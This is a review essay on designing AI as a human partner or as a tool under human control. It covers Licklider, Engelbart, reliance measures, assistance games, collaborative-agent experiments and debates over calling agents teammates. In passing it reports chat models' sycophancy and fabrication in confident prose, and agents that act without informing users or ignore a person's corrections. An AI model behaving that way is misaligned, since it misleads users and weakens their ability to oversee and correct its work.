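# Human-AI symbiosis as a design goal: what it requires and how it fails

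## What human-AI symbiosis means

Human-AI symbiosis is a close working partnership in which a person and a machine each contribute what the other lacks. Engineers can instead design AI as an instrument under a person's control, as a system that does the work alone, or as something that adapts to its user's needs and feelings. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described the idea of symbiosis in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), long before the technology made it practical. At the time, using a computer usually meant handing a problem to a programmer and waiting for a printout. Later writers still either build on the paper or argue with it.

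### Licklider's proposal

Licklider took the word from biology, and his example was the fig tree. Only one insect, a small wasp, pollinates it, and the wasp's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp cannot eat without the tree. Licklider wanted the same mutual dependence between two very unlike things. People, as he described them, are slow and imprecise but flexible, able to change their plans as new information comes in. The computers of 1960 were fast and exact, but they performed only one or a few elementary operations at a time, and only those that someone had laid down in advance. (The comparison has a limit. A computer gets nothing out of the arrangement that corresponds to the wasp's food.)

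The first of Licklider's two aims was to bring computers into the stage of work when people are still deciding what the problem is. Computers of the time could handle only problems that someone had already fully formulated, and a run stopped if it reached a case the programmer had not foreseen. Licklider granted that a user who can think a problem through beforehand doesn't need a partner. But many problems can be solved faster by guided trial and error, with the machine revealing flaws in the reasoning along the way, and some problems nobody can formulate at all without a machine's help.

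The other aim was for people and computers to think together in real time. Licklider imagined a commander directing a battle with a computer used in the ordinary way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The commander gets twenty feet of paper full of numbers that only suggest a tactic needing further simulation, and the battle is already over. Licklider wanted the kind of exchange a person has with a colleague "whose competence supplements your own".

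In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also take over when something very improbable happens, because with so many improbable events possible, there is a fair chance that one will occur. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data, runs simulations, plots graphs, answers questions and does the clerical work between decisions. It can also attempt diagnosis and pattern-matching, but Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in those tasks. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of such proposals, calls this a "co-equal" partnership. That goes further than Licklider, whose partners depend on each other but with the human in charge, "at least in the early years".

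Licklider used a log of his own working hours as evidence that the machine's share of the work was worth having. He kept it in the spring and summer of 1957, after looking for a time-and-motion study of scientific thinking and finding none. Record-keeping soon became his main activity, so he cut back on the detail. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures into a comparable form, after which he could see what he needed to know in a few seconds.

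Licklider's log is weak evidence because he was both its only subject and its observer, and he admitted that his sampling was inadequate. He also made a more interesting and, I think, more lasting observation, which he did not quantify.

 

His choice of what to attempt depended, to an embarrassing degree, on whether the clerical work was feasible. If clerical work limits which questions a scientist takes up, removing it changes which questions the scientist studies as well as how quickly.

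*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides something like Licklider's log on a larger scale. It surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and that most of this time goes back into research. These are the scientists' own estimates, in a study that Google co-led. The respondents also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a good deal of time spent verifying AI output. AI has removed some of the preparation that filled Licklider's days, but checking takes up part of the time freed.

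Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the first, which the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. At the opposite extreme, engineers had meant to automate a system completely, but people stayed on to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. Licklider suggested that North might call such systems "humanly extended machines".

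A doctor who reads scans could work with software in three ways. Software that enlarges and sharpens the image extends the doctor's vision. If an automatic reader handles most scans and the doctor reads only the ones it cannot process, the doctor is doing what the automation can't. Symbiosis would look more like a doctor who questions the system about a shadow, has it pull up similar cases, and ends up asking a different question about the patient. The same software might be used in all three ways, so you can't tell from the software alone whether a hospital has achieved symbiosis.

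### The vocabulary of success and failure

Writers on human-AI symbiosis use its terms loosely. Tong notes that "augmented" and "symbiotic" intelligence often mean the same thing. Experimenters need stricter definitions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments, provides them. Let $H$, $A$, and $P$ be the scores of the person alone, the AI alone, and the pair.

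- **Augmentation** means that the person with AI does better than the person alone: $P > H$. A doctor who reads 80 scans in 100 correctly gets 86 right with AI advice.
- **Synergy**, which some papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone: $P > \max(H, A)$. If the AI alone gets 90 right, the doctor's 86 falls short, and the pair would need at least 91.

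These tests differ only when the AI is stronger than the person. In that case, a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do better to let the AI read the scans alone than to settle for 86. Augmentation is still the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. On average, the pooled experiments showed augmentation without synergy, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI.

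Neither test covers everything Licklider wanted. Measuring synergy requires a score for each party working alone, which excludes tasks that neither could do without the other. Licklider's first aim was to help with problems that nobody had yet formulated, but about 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options.

Three more terms describe what the person does with the machine's advice.

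- **Over-reliance** is accepting advice that is wrong: the AI passes a tumour as harmless, and the doctor agrees.
- **Under-reliance** is rejecting advice that is right: the AI flags a real tumour, and the doctor dismisses it.
- **Appropriate reliance** is following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong: the doctor accepts the correct flag and catches the missed tumour.

Even very experienced radiologists can rely too heavily on AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from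 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures show how readers respond to supposed AI advice but provide little evidence about error rates in a working clinic.

Reliance differs from trust because it is a behaviour. A doctor may distrust a system and still follow it to save time at the end of a shift. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They also count it as over-reliance when a person delegates a decision that they should not have delegated at all.

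Researchers disagree about whether a doctor has over-relied on an AI when both independently make the same mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments use a "traditional" view that compares only the AI's advice with the final decision, so the shared mistake counts as over-reliance. Another ten record the person's judgement before the advice arrives and count only cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. They exclude the shared mistake because the advice changed nothing. The remaining two assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

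### How today's systems differ from Licklider's machines

Licklider thought that language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. People could give another person just a goal, but they had to give a computer every step, as if a driver leaving Boston for Los Angeles needed the whole route written out. He thought real-time partnership would probably require a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and he reported that several organisations would gladly try to build one in five years. Chat models have largely removed this obstacle by letting users state goals and receive replies in ordinary language.

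Licklider's computer halted when it met a case its programmer had not foreseen, which gave the user a useful warning. A chat model will often produce a fluent answer instead, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that fabricated content appears in the same confident prose as fact. They add that a system able to discuss almost anything can falsely seem competent at everything, and that models tend towards sycophancy, sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. People also turn to chat models for emotional support and company, which Licklider's plan did not include.

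The division of labour has also shifted since Licklider, who reserved both hypotheses and evaluation for people. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, but this doesn't show how carefully they read the other responses.

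Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, shift Licklider's boundary between routine work and judgement further. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a possible future in which agents propose hypotheses and design experiments, and the hard part becomes validating their many ideas. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities needed for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Judgement lags behind these abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Licklider's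 boundary has survived in part, but machines can now do much of what he assigned to people.

### Four views of what to build

Some people want AI to work as a teammate, with the person and the system adjusting to each other over time. Others, drawing on Douglas Engelbart's 1962 programme for augmenting human intellect, want AI to be a powerful tool that leaves control and responsibility with people. A third group thinks partnership is temporary, as Licklider suspected, and expects AI to do most work better alone. A fourth group wants AI to serve people's social and psychological needs over a lasting relationship without exploiting them, an aim known as socioaffective alignment.

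These views differ most clearly on performance. If human-AI pairs seldom outperform the AI alone, that removes the simplest argument for the partnership view and supports the passing-stage view. It matters less to the tool view, which rests on control as well as performance. The views also differ on who should have the last word when person and system disagree, which no experiment can settle.

Experiments can help with the remaining disputes. One is whether people can tell good advice from bad, and which designs help them do it, since a doctor who accepts every suggestion is neither a partner to the system nor in control of it. Another is how prolonged use affects people's unaided skill, because the partnership will not last long if the person gradually forgets how to do the work. The last is whether a warm and agreeable system meets its users' needs or makes them more dependent and easier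 to mislead.

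## The case for AI as a partner and what partnership requires

People often can't state what they want until they see part of the result. Someone planning a holiday may ask for a week of museums, then read the draft and realise they would rather spend two of the days by the sea. This is the best reason to build AI as a partner, because it still applies when models become more capable. A model that is better at planning trips still has to find out which trip this traveller wants. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, add that the user may know things the system doesn't, or may need to keep control of the decision.

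The AI company Thinking Machines argues in *Interaction Models* (2026) that the usual chat interface shuts people out. The model takes in nothing while the user types and nothing new while it replies, so much of what the user knows never reaches it. The company compares this to settling a crucial disagreement by email. A user who could watch the model work and interject could correct a wrong assumption before later steps depended on it.

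The evidence for this is mixed. Thinking Machines quotes another developer's report on a frontier model, which found the benefits "less clear" when people worked with the model interactively and better coding results when it ran alone for long stretches. Thinking Machines attributes this to bad interfaces, and it is selling an alternative to them. The results could also mean that people add little to a coding task once they have described it. The argument shows that people need to keep informing and correcting the system during the work, but those who want AI to be a tool can accept that too, so it doesn't show that AI should be a teammate.

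### What teammates need from each other

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) started from how people coordinate and asked what a machine would have to do to join in. They named four requirements: an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground.

Klein and colleagues call the agreement between partners a Basic Compact, and it usually goes unspoken. Each party puts the shared goal ahead of some of its own short-term aims, helps to clear up misunderstandings, and warns the others before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers not to expect normal driving. A machine would have to signal that it is failing or can't do its part. Klein and colleagues thought that no automation of their time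 or the near future could fully enter such an agreement. They expected that machines might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance.

Teammates also have to predict each other to plan their own parts. People who have worked together for years do this from experience, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. Aircraft automation was often hard to predict, and pilots using highly automated flight management systems sometimes couldn't tell what the system was doing, why, or what it would do next. Klein and colleagues noted that the more a machine adapts to its user, the harder it may be to predict, and the less willing the user may be to adapt in return.

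Mutual directability means that each party can redirect the other as conditions change. For machines, Klein and colleagues had in mind explicit limits that people can tighten or loosen while the system runs. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, pair directability with observability, because users can't redirect a system if they can't see what it is doing. The machine should also be able to redirect the person, as when a doctor's AI partner sends the doctor back to a scan the doctor has already cleared.

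Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share, and they must constantly maintain it. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of the staff had noticed it, and had to call to check. Automation can erode common ground without anyone noticing. When ice on an aircraft's wings makes the lift uneven, the automation can correct for it without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can do. The crew may then take over too late, or unprepared. A fixed alarm seldom solves this, because a threshold that suits one situation triggers the alarm too early or too late in another.

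This signalling and checking takes time and energy, so Klein and colleagues also expect teammates to keep that effort low. An autopilot that announced every small correction would make the important one hard to notice.

### Shared mental models, and how an update can break them

Teammates coordinate more easily when they have a shared mental model, meaning an overlapping understanding of the task, each other's abilities and who does what. Tong divides it into four parts. For a doctor working with an AI that reads scans, the task model covers what they are looking for. The equipment model covers how the software works and where it fails, such as on dense tissue. The team model covers what the doctor and the software are each good at, and the interaction model covers who decides and when the doctor should step in. Studies of human teams have linked better shared models to better performance.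 Tong proposes that people and AI can build them too, if the system explains itself and both sides adapt, but this is a synthesis of other people's work, not an experimental result.

In co-adaptation, the person and the system each change their behaviour in response to the other over time. For example, a doctor learns which of the system's flags to double-check, and the system learns from the doctor's corrections. *Design Considerations for Future Human-AI Ecosystems* (Metcalfe and van Diggelen, 2021) concludes that testing such a system once before handing it over isn't enough, because the system keeps changing. The paper calls for evaluation throughout use and for users to take part in the design.

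A system often changes because its developer replaces the model, regardless of what users have learned about the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate replacement can make the team perform worse.

Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 80 right, with all 20 errors on dense tissue. The doctor has learned to ignore it there and gets 15 of those 20 right unaided, so together they get 95 right. The developer then installs a version that gets 90 right. It reads dense tissue without error but makes 10 errors on ordinary scans, where the doctor has learned to trust it. The doctor accepts all 10 errors and still ignores the AI on dense tissue, making the usual five mistakes there. Together they now get only 85 right, even though the AI is more accurate than before.

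Unless somebody pointed out the new version's weak spots, the doctor would have to learn them through errors on real patients. Bansal and colleagues found that existing learning algorithms, tested in three high-stakes domains, did not produce updates compatible with what users had already learned. Their remedy was to penalise new errors, such as the 10 on ordinary scans, during retraining. This may reduce overall accuracy, so a developer has to decide how much to give up. The problem is probably harder with a chat model, because users learn how it behaves across a huge range of requests and can't easily find out which behaviours an update has changed.

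### Acting for someone whose goal is uncertain

Metcalfe and van Diggelen also say that a person can delegate a single skilled action, a prepared routine with its own rules or, as systems improve, just a goal. Delegating a goal only works if the system has understood it, and the holidaymaker's first request shows how easily a stated goal can be incomplete.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this situation mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to watch the person and learn before committing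 to a course of action.

The person can also gain by teaching. In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple $1-\theta$. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A person with $\theta = 0.52$ very slightly prefers paperclips. Considering the first move alone, making two paperclips is best, because they are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips may infer a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of $92 \times 0.52 = 47.84$. If the person makes one of each and the robot infers near-indifference, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. The person loses 0.04 on the first move but gains more than 3 overall. This depends on the robot interpreting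 the choice as a signal, so the person and the robot have to be able to predict each other.

In the game, the person already knows what they want and only the robot is unsure. That doesn't fit the holidaymaker who discovers halfway through that they like the sea, or the problems Licklider cared about most, which nobody had yet formulated.

In principle, solving an assistance game also determines when the system should ask a question, but solving one for a realistic task is very hard. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a much simpler calculation used in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. LookOut used a text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate from the open email the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it waited, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in an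 appointment.

Leave asking aside for a moment. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the appointment. Compared with doing nothing, acting brings a benefit $b$ if the user does want it and does harm $h$ if not. Acting is worthwhile when $pb$ is greater than $(1-p)h$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{h}{b+h}.$$

If an unwanted appointment does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when $p$ is above 0.75. Horvitz uses four utilities, one for each combination of whether the program acts and whether the user wants the appointment, but the threshold is the same.

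A similar rule, simpler than anything LookOut needed, covers the choice between asking and acting. Let $p$ now be the chance that the system's best guess is right, $L$ the loss from a wrong act and $c$ the cost of asking. The system should ask when

$$(1-p) \times L > c.$$

With $L = 10$ and $c = 1$, a system that is 70% sure of its guess has an expected loss of 3 if it acts, so it should ask. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.5, so it should act. The break-even point is 90%. If the loss from a mistake is 100 instead of 10, as it might be when the task is deleting files rather than drafting an email, the break-even point rises to 99%, and a system that is 95% sure should ask.

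The rule assumes that the user will answer correctly and that $p$ is accurate. A system that estimates a 95% chance of being right, but is right only 70% of the time, will act without asking and lose 3 on average, when asking would have lost 1. Horvitz also tried to reduce the harm from wrong guesses. When LookOut couldn't work out a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user was too busy to answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

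### Training and testing models as collaborators

Developers commonly train chat models to produce the best single reply, which discourages questions. A question can look like a poor reply even if it leads to a much better result three turns later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply for its effect on the whole conversation. After a candidate reply, a second model played the user and carried the conversation forward for a few turns. The reward was the average score of the conversations that resulted:

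$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\ 1) + R_{\text{judge}}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the final document, program or answer meets the user's goal. The second subtracts a penalty for length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\lambda$ sets how steep that penalty is. The penalty works somewhat like $c$, the penalty for asking. The last term is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

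In one example, the simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed it should also convert everything to lower case and remove common words, and its program was wrong. The model trained with the new reward first asked what the user wanted, and its program passed every test.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an AI assistant, over at least eight turns. Some used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and some used the same model with an instruction to ask questions. The rest used a version trained with the new reward. Compared with the plain model, this version raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. About 57% of its users rated their document 9 or 10, against 39% of the plain model's users. The writers were rating their own documents, so other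 readers might not have seen the same improvement.

Merely instructing the model to ask questions worked less well. People using the instructed model took longer than those using the plain model, and one complained that it asked the same questions over and over. The problem was milder with the trained model, though one user had to repeat information already given. A user of the plain model had the opposite complaint: "The AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

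The trained model also asked more questions on a type of task it hadn't been trained on. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Training had made it much more likely to ask for clarification, but only somewhat better at judging when clarification was needed.

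*Collaborative Gym* tests agents that work alongside a person. Shao and colleagues built a workspace that both could edit and where either could send a message at any time. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent running on GPT-4o to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write the related-work section of a research paper. They then compared the result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from their original request. They preferred the joint result for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the analyses and 66% of the related-work sections. With only 50 sessions per task, the last figure could plausibly be as low as 53%.

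The autonomous agent never received the information people gave their partner agent during the session, so the comparison mainly shows how much that information helped. This supports the case for partnership that began with the holidaymaker. The comparison can't show synergy, because nobody in the experiment did the task without an agent.

Collaboration also had drawbacks. When Shao and colleagues used simulated users instead of people and set a 30-step limit, the GPT-4o agent finished 74% of its travel plans, compared with 87% when it worked alone. Real participants finished every task because they made sure of it themselves. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, call the effort people spend bridging such gaps "invisible compensatory labor", which a 100% success rate doesn't show. Participants writing about related work often had to give step-by-step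 instructions, and they rated the collaboration only 3.06 out of 5.

Letting people and AI agents work without taking turns seems to help. Shao and colleagues had 20 professionals try the same agent with and without enforced turns, and 70% preferred working without them. For travel planning, satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5 without enforced turns, though the quality of the plans barely changed.

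The real-time systems of 2026 take this further. Thinking Machines' model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, so it can keep listening and watching while it talks. It passes harder problems to a slower model in the background and works the results into the conversation as they arrive. *DuplexOmni* (2026) similarly separates a fast layer for conversation from a slower one for thinking. Thinking Machines reported that its model scored 77.8 on a benchmark of interruptions, background speech and similar events, while the best competitor it tested scored 54.3. But the benchmark uses recorded audio, so it can't measure whether people get more done with the system.

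### Which requirements today's systems meet

Directability is the requirement that current systems come closest to meeting, at least in one direction. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models that can listen while they talk, on actions such as waiting, stopping and interrupting. Thinking Machines' model was not among them. All four commercial models stopped talking every time the user broke in. Redirecting a model without stopping it was much harder. When a listener's brief remark called for a shorter or simpler explanation, the models usually kept talking, as they should have. But when they did keep talking, they shortened the explanation only 4.5% of the time and simplified it only 5.7% of the time.

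The models rarely direct the person. *DuplexAct* includes situations in which a good partner would interrupt, some involving safety at home or in a car. The best of the four commercial models interrupted in 8.8% of these cases, and one never did. Moshi, an open model, interrupted in 67.5% of them but never said what the situation called for. This matters for the doctor who has cleared a scan too quickly, because a partner that waits for its turn won't catch the mistake in time.

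People and AI models have trouble predicting each other. People can't count on a model to behave the same way after an update, and the speech models are poor at anticipating people. The models succeeded in 61% of cases where they should have waited before replying, but in only 8% of cases where they should have replied immediately. Dong and colleagues suspect that the models have learned one way of entering a conversation and don't adjust it to the speaker.

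AI systems do somewhat better at maintaining common ground. When the commercial speech models replied in time, about four in five replies addressed what the user meant and respected any corrections the user had made. Common ground broke down more often over longer tasks. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of their sessions with real people, and failures to keep track of the task or the collaboration in 40%. Some agents kept working without telling the user what they were doing, or asked questions the user had already answered. Those agents ran on a 2024 model, so the rates probably overstate the problem for current agents.

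The Basic Compact is the furthest from being met. A chat model can take on a goal that a user states, and training can make it ask more questions. Whether it accepts the goal in the sense that Klein and colleagues intended is partly a philosophical question, which tests of behaviour can't settle. They also required a partner to signal when it can't do its part, which is easier to check. One agent in *Collaborative Gym* kept running into the same errors in its code and ignored the person's suggestions, without asking for help.

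## The case for AI as a tool under human control

When an agent keeps repeating an error, people who want AI to be a tool blame the design. They think the user should have been able to see the error, stop the agent and change its course, regardless of how it responded to advice. They care much more about how much the person can see and do than about whether the machine behaves like a colleague.

### Engelbart's trained person

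Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted to improve the whole system of a person and three kinds of aid that the person is trained to use: artefacts (physical things such as pencils and computers), language (the concepts and symbols the person thinks with) and methodology (the procedures for organising the work). He called this system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained.

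A hospital that buys better software for reading scans has changed only the tool. The software may help little if the doctors have no routine for comparing its flags with older scans and no practice in judging those flags.

A better artefact can also change the method. Engelbart imagined a writing machine with a stylus that copied lines from old drafts into a new one. It would save retyping, and writers who could easily rearrange a draft could also put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later. He also tested a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, less precise and more tiring. He suggested that people who had only such pencils would have attempted fewer long calculations and written arguments, and that their society would have developed differently. The test showed only that a bad tool makes writing harder, so his suggestions about the wider effects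 are conjecture.

Tong traces the "teammate" idea to Licklider and the "tool" idea to Engelbart, though their own texts are closer than this suggests. Licklider put the person in charge, and Engelbart wrote of "cooperative interaction" between people and artefacts. Engelbart even imagined an architect working with a computer "clerk" that calculates when a window will throw glare onto the road. But he credited the added intelligence to the whole system of person and aids, and the clerk needs only to show the architect what he asks to see, without any commitment to a shared goal.

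### High control with high automation

Engineers have often assumed that more automation means less human control. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it acts if the person approves, acts unless the person vetoes it in time, or acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it ignores the person.

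Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaced this single scale with two, one for automation and one for human control. His examples fall into four groups:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Phone camera |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone camera sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands and difficult light. The user still chooses the subject, the framing and the moment, and sees on the screen roughly what the picture will look like. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can move the focus by touching the person's face on the screen. The automation doesn't reduce the user's control, because the error is visible before the user takes the picture, one touch corrects it, and a bad photo does almost no harm.

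Shneiderman didn't want every machine to combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano partly for the pleasure of getting better at it. He also thought designers could automate too much or give people too much control, errors that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. His example of over-automation was the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The manual didn't mention it, and nobody had trained the pilots to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, so aircraft have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear touches the ground.

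"Control" is a loose term in this framework. Shneiderman gives the example of a pump that delivers pain relief when a hospital patient squeezes a trigger. In his preferred version, sensors and machine learning choose the dose and the pump prevents overdoses. He counts this as high control, although the patient sets neither the dose nor the limit. That makes sense if control means getting what you ask for within safe bounds, but someone else could reasonably rate its level of control lower. Shneiderman acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of both control and automation.

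People also need time to intervene. Authority and a stop button do not give them control if the system acts faster than they can react. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading software that could destabilise a market before any trader reacted.

### The objection to "teammates"

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a later book, Shneiderman objects to designing computers as teammates mainly because computers can't be morally or legally responsible for anything. Neil Armstrong used a great deal of automation to land the Lunar Module, but he was in charge and the module was not his partner. Shneiderman also cites Lionel Robert's warning that humanlike robots lead to misplaced trust. People may become attached to them and misuse them, expect them to take responsibility, or misjudge what they are suitable for.

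The teammate metaphor can also lead designers to build worse machines. One team designed a rescue robot that sent the operator text messages describing what its camera saw, when the video itself would have conveyed more information faster. Shneiderman wants designers to stop using human teams as their model, though he doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether calling AI a tool or an employee changes how people check its work. They recruited 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and gave them five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were the same for everyone in a given field, but some managers read that an AI tool had produced them, others that an "AI employee" had, and others that a human employee had.

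Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. It did have an effect among the 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In that group, managers who saw the "AI employee" label caught 16% fewer errors than those who saw the "AI tool" label, a difference of about 7 percentage points. They were also 22 points more likely to ask for further review. They assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI.

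This supports Shneiderman's warning only for some workplaces. Organisations that put AI on their organisation charts tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance, so something other than the chart may explain why the label mattered there. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18% drop in errors found, but does not mention that the result is limited to some workplaces.

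*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that managers checked most carefully when they believed a person had done the work. This complicates the warning further, because the managers who caught fewer errors weren't simply treating the AI as they would treat a colleague. One manager described an agent called Kevin, whose errors prompt the question "Why did Kevin make a mistake?", though a human employee could lose a bonus over the same error.

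### Why the joins should show

Designers often try to make software seamless, so that users don't notice where one part ends and another begins. The computer scientist Mark Weiser instead favoured "beautiful seams". *PatchLens* (2026) recounts how later researchers built on his idea to argue for revealing seams on purpose.

If software drafts half of a scan report and a doctor writes the rest, with nothing to distinguish the two, a second doctor can't tell which sentences came from someone who had looked at the scan. The second doctor then has to either check the whole report or trust all of it. Marking the software's sentences would show the second doctor what to check first.

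Hidden joins can also lead people to assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that took part in the group chats of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. One employee said that when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues stayed silent because they assumed someone was handling it, though the agent wasn't helping. Qadri and colleagues recommend distinct visual markers for actions an AI starts.

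Seamless output may also discourage people from thinking about it. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) warns that seamless interfaces can hinder reflection and informed decisions. *Drag or Traction* (2026) applies this point to designers, who may fixate on an AI's idea when it looks finished, and examines deliberately less seamless output meant to get them to work on the idea themselves.

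No system can show everything, though, and a camera that displayed every calculation would be unusable. *PatchLens* suggests that what a system shows should depend on what the user is meant to do with the information. The camera shows where it has focused because the user can move the focus. Showing a join also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues knew which documents were supposed to have come from an AI, and some still checked them less carefully under one label than another.

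### When the tool takes the initiative

The camera suits Shneiderman's argument because the photographer always chooses what to photograph. Qadri and colleagues write that a person using a traditional tool starts the action, sets its limits and answers for the result. The agent they studied could file bug reports and schedule meetings in response to something it read in a chat. It once tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs when nobody was operating it the way a photographer operates a camera.

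Some education researchers welcome this change. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) distinguishes a tool that reacts to students from a partner that joins their discussion and does part of the arguing. If the AI's contributions change what the group thinks, calling it a tool leaves out much of what it does.

Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, calls any computer "just a tool (or a supertool)", because only people have goals and intentions. In an exchange that Shneiderman printed, the information scientist Chirag Shah agreed about what computers are but thought the phrase understated the stakes, because computers, unlike hammers, can change what their users believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn.

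Qadri and colleagues also reject the label "teammate", and propose treating agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor" with separate permissions and rules. Human teams rely on people caring about their reputations and feeling shame, so calling an agent a teammate makes it unclear who is accountable. Their evidence is 17 interviews at one company. Some of the authors built the agent, although separate researchers ran the interviews. The interviews show that the camera comparison can fail, but not how often.

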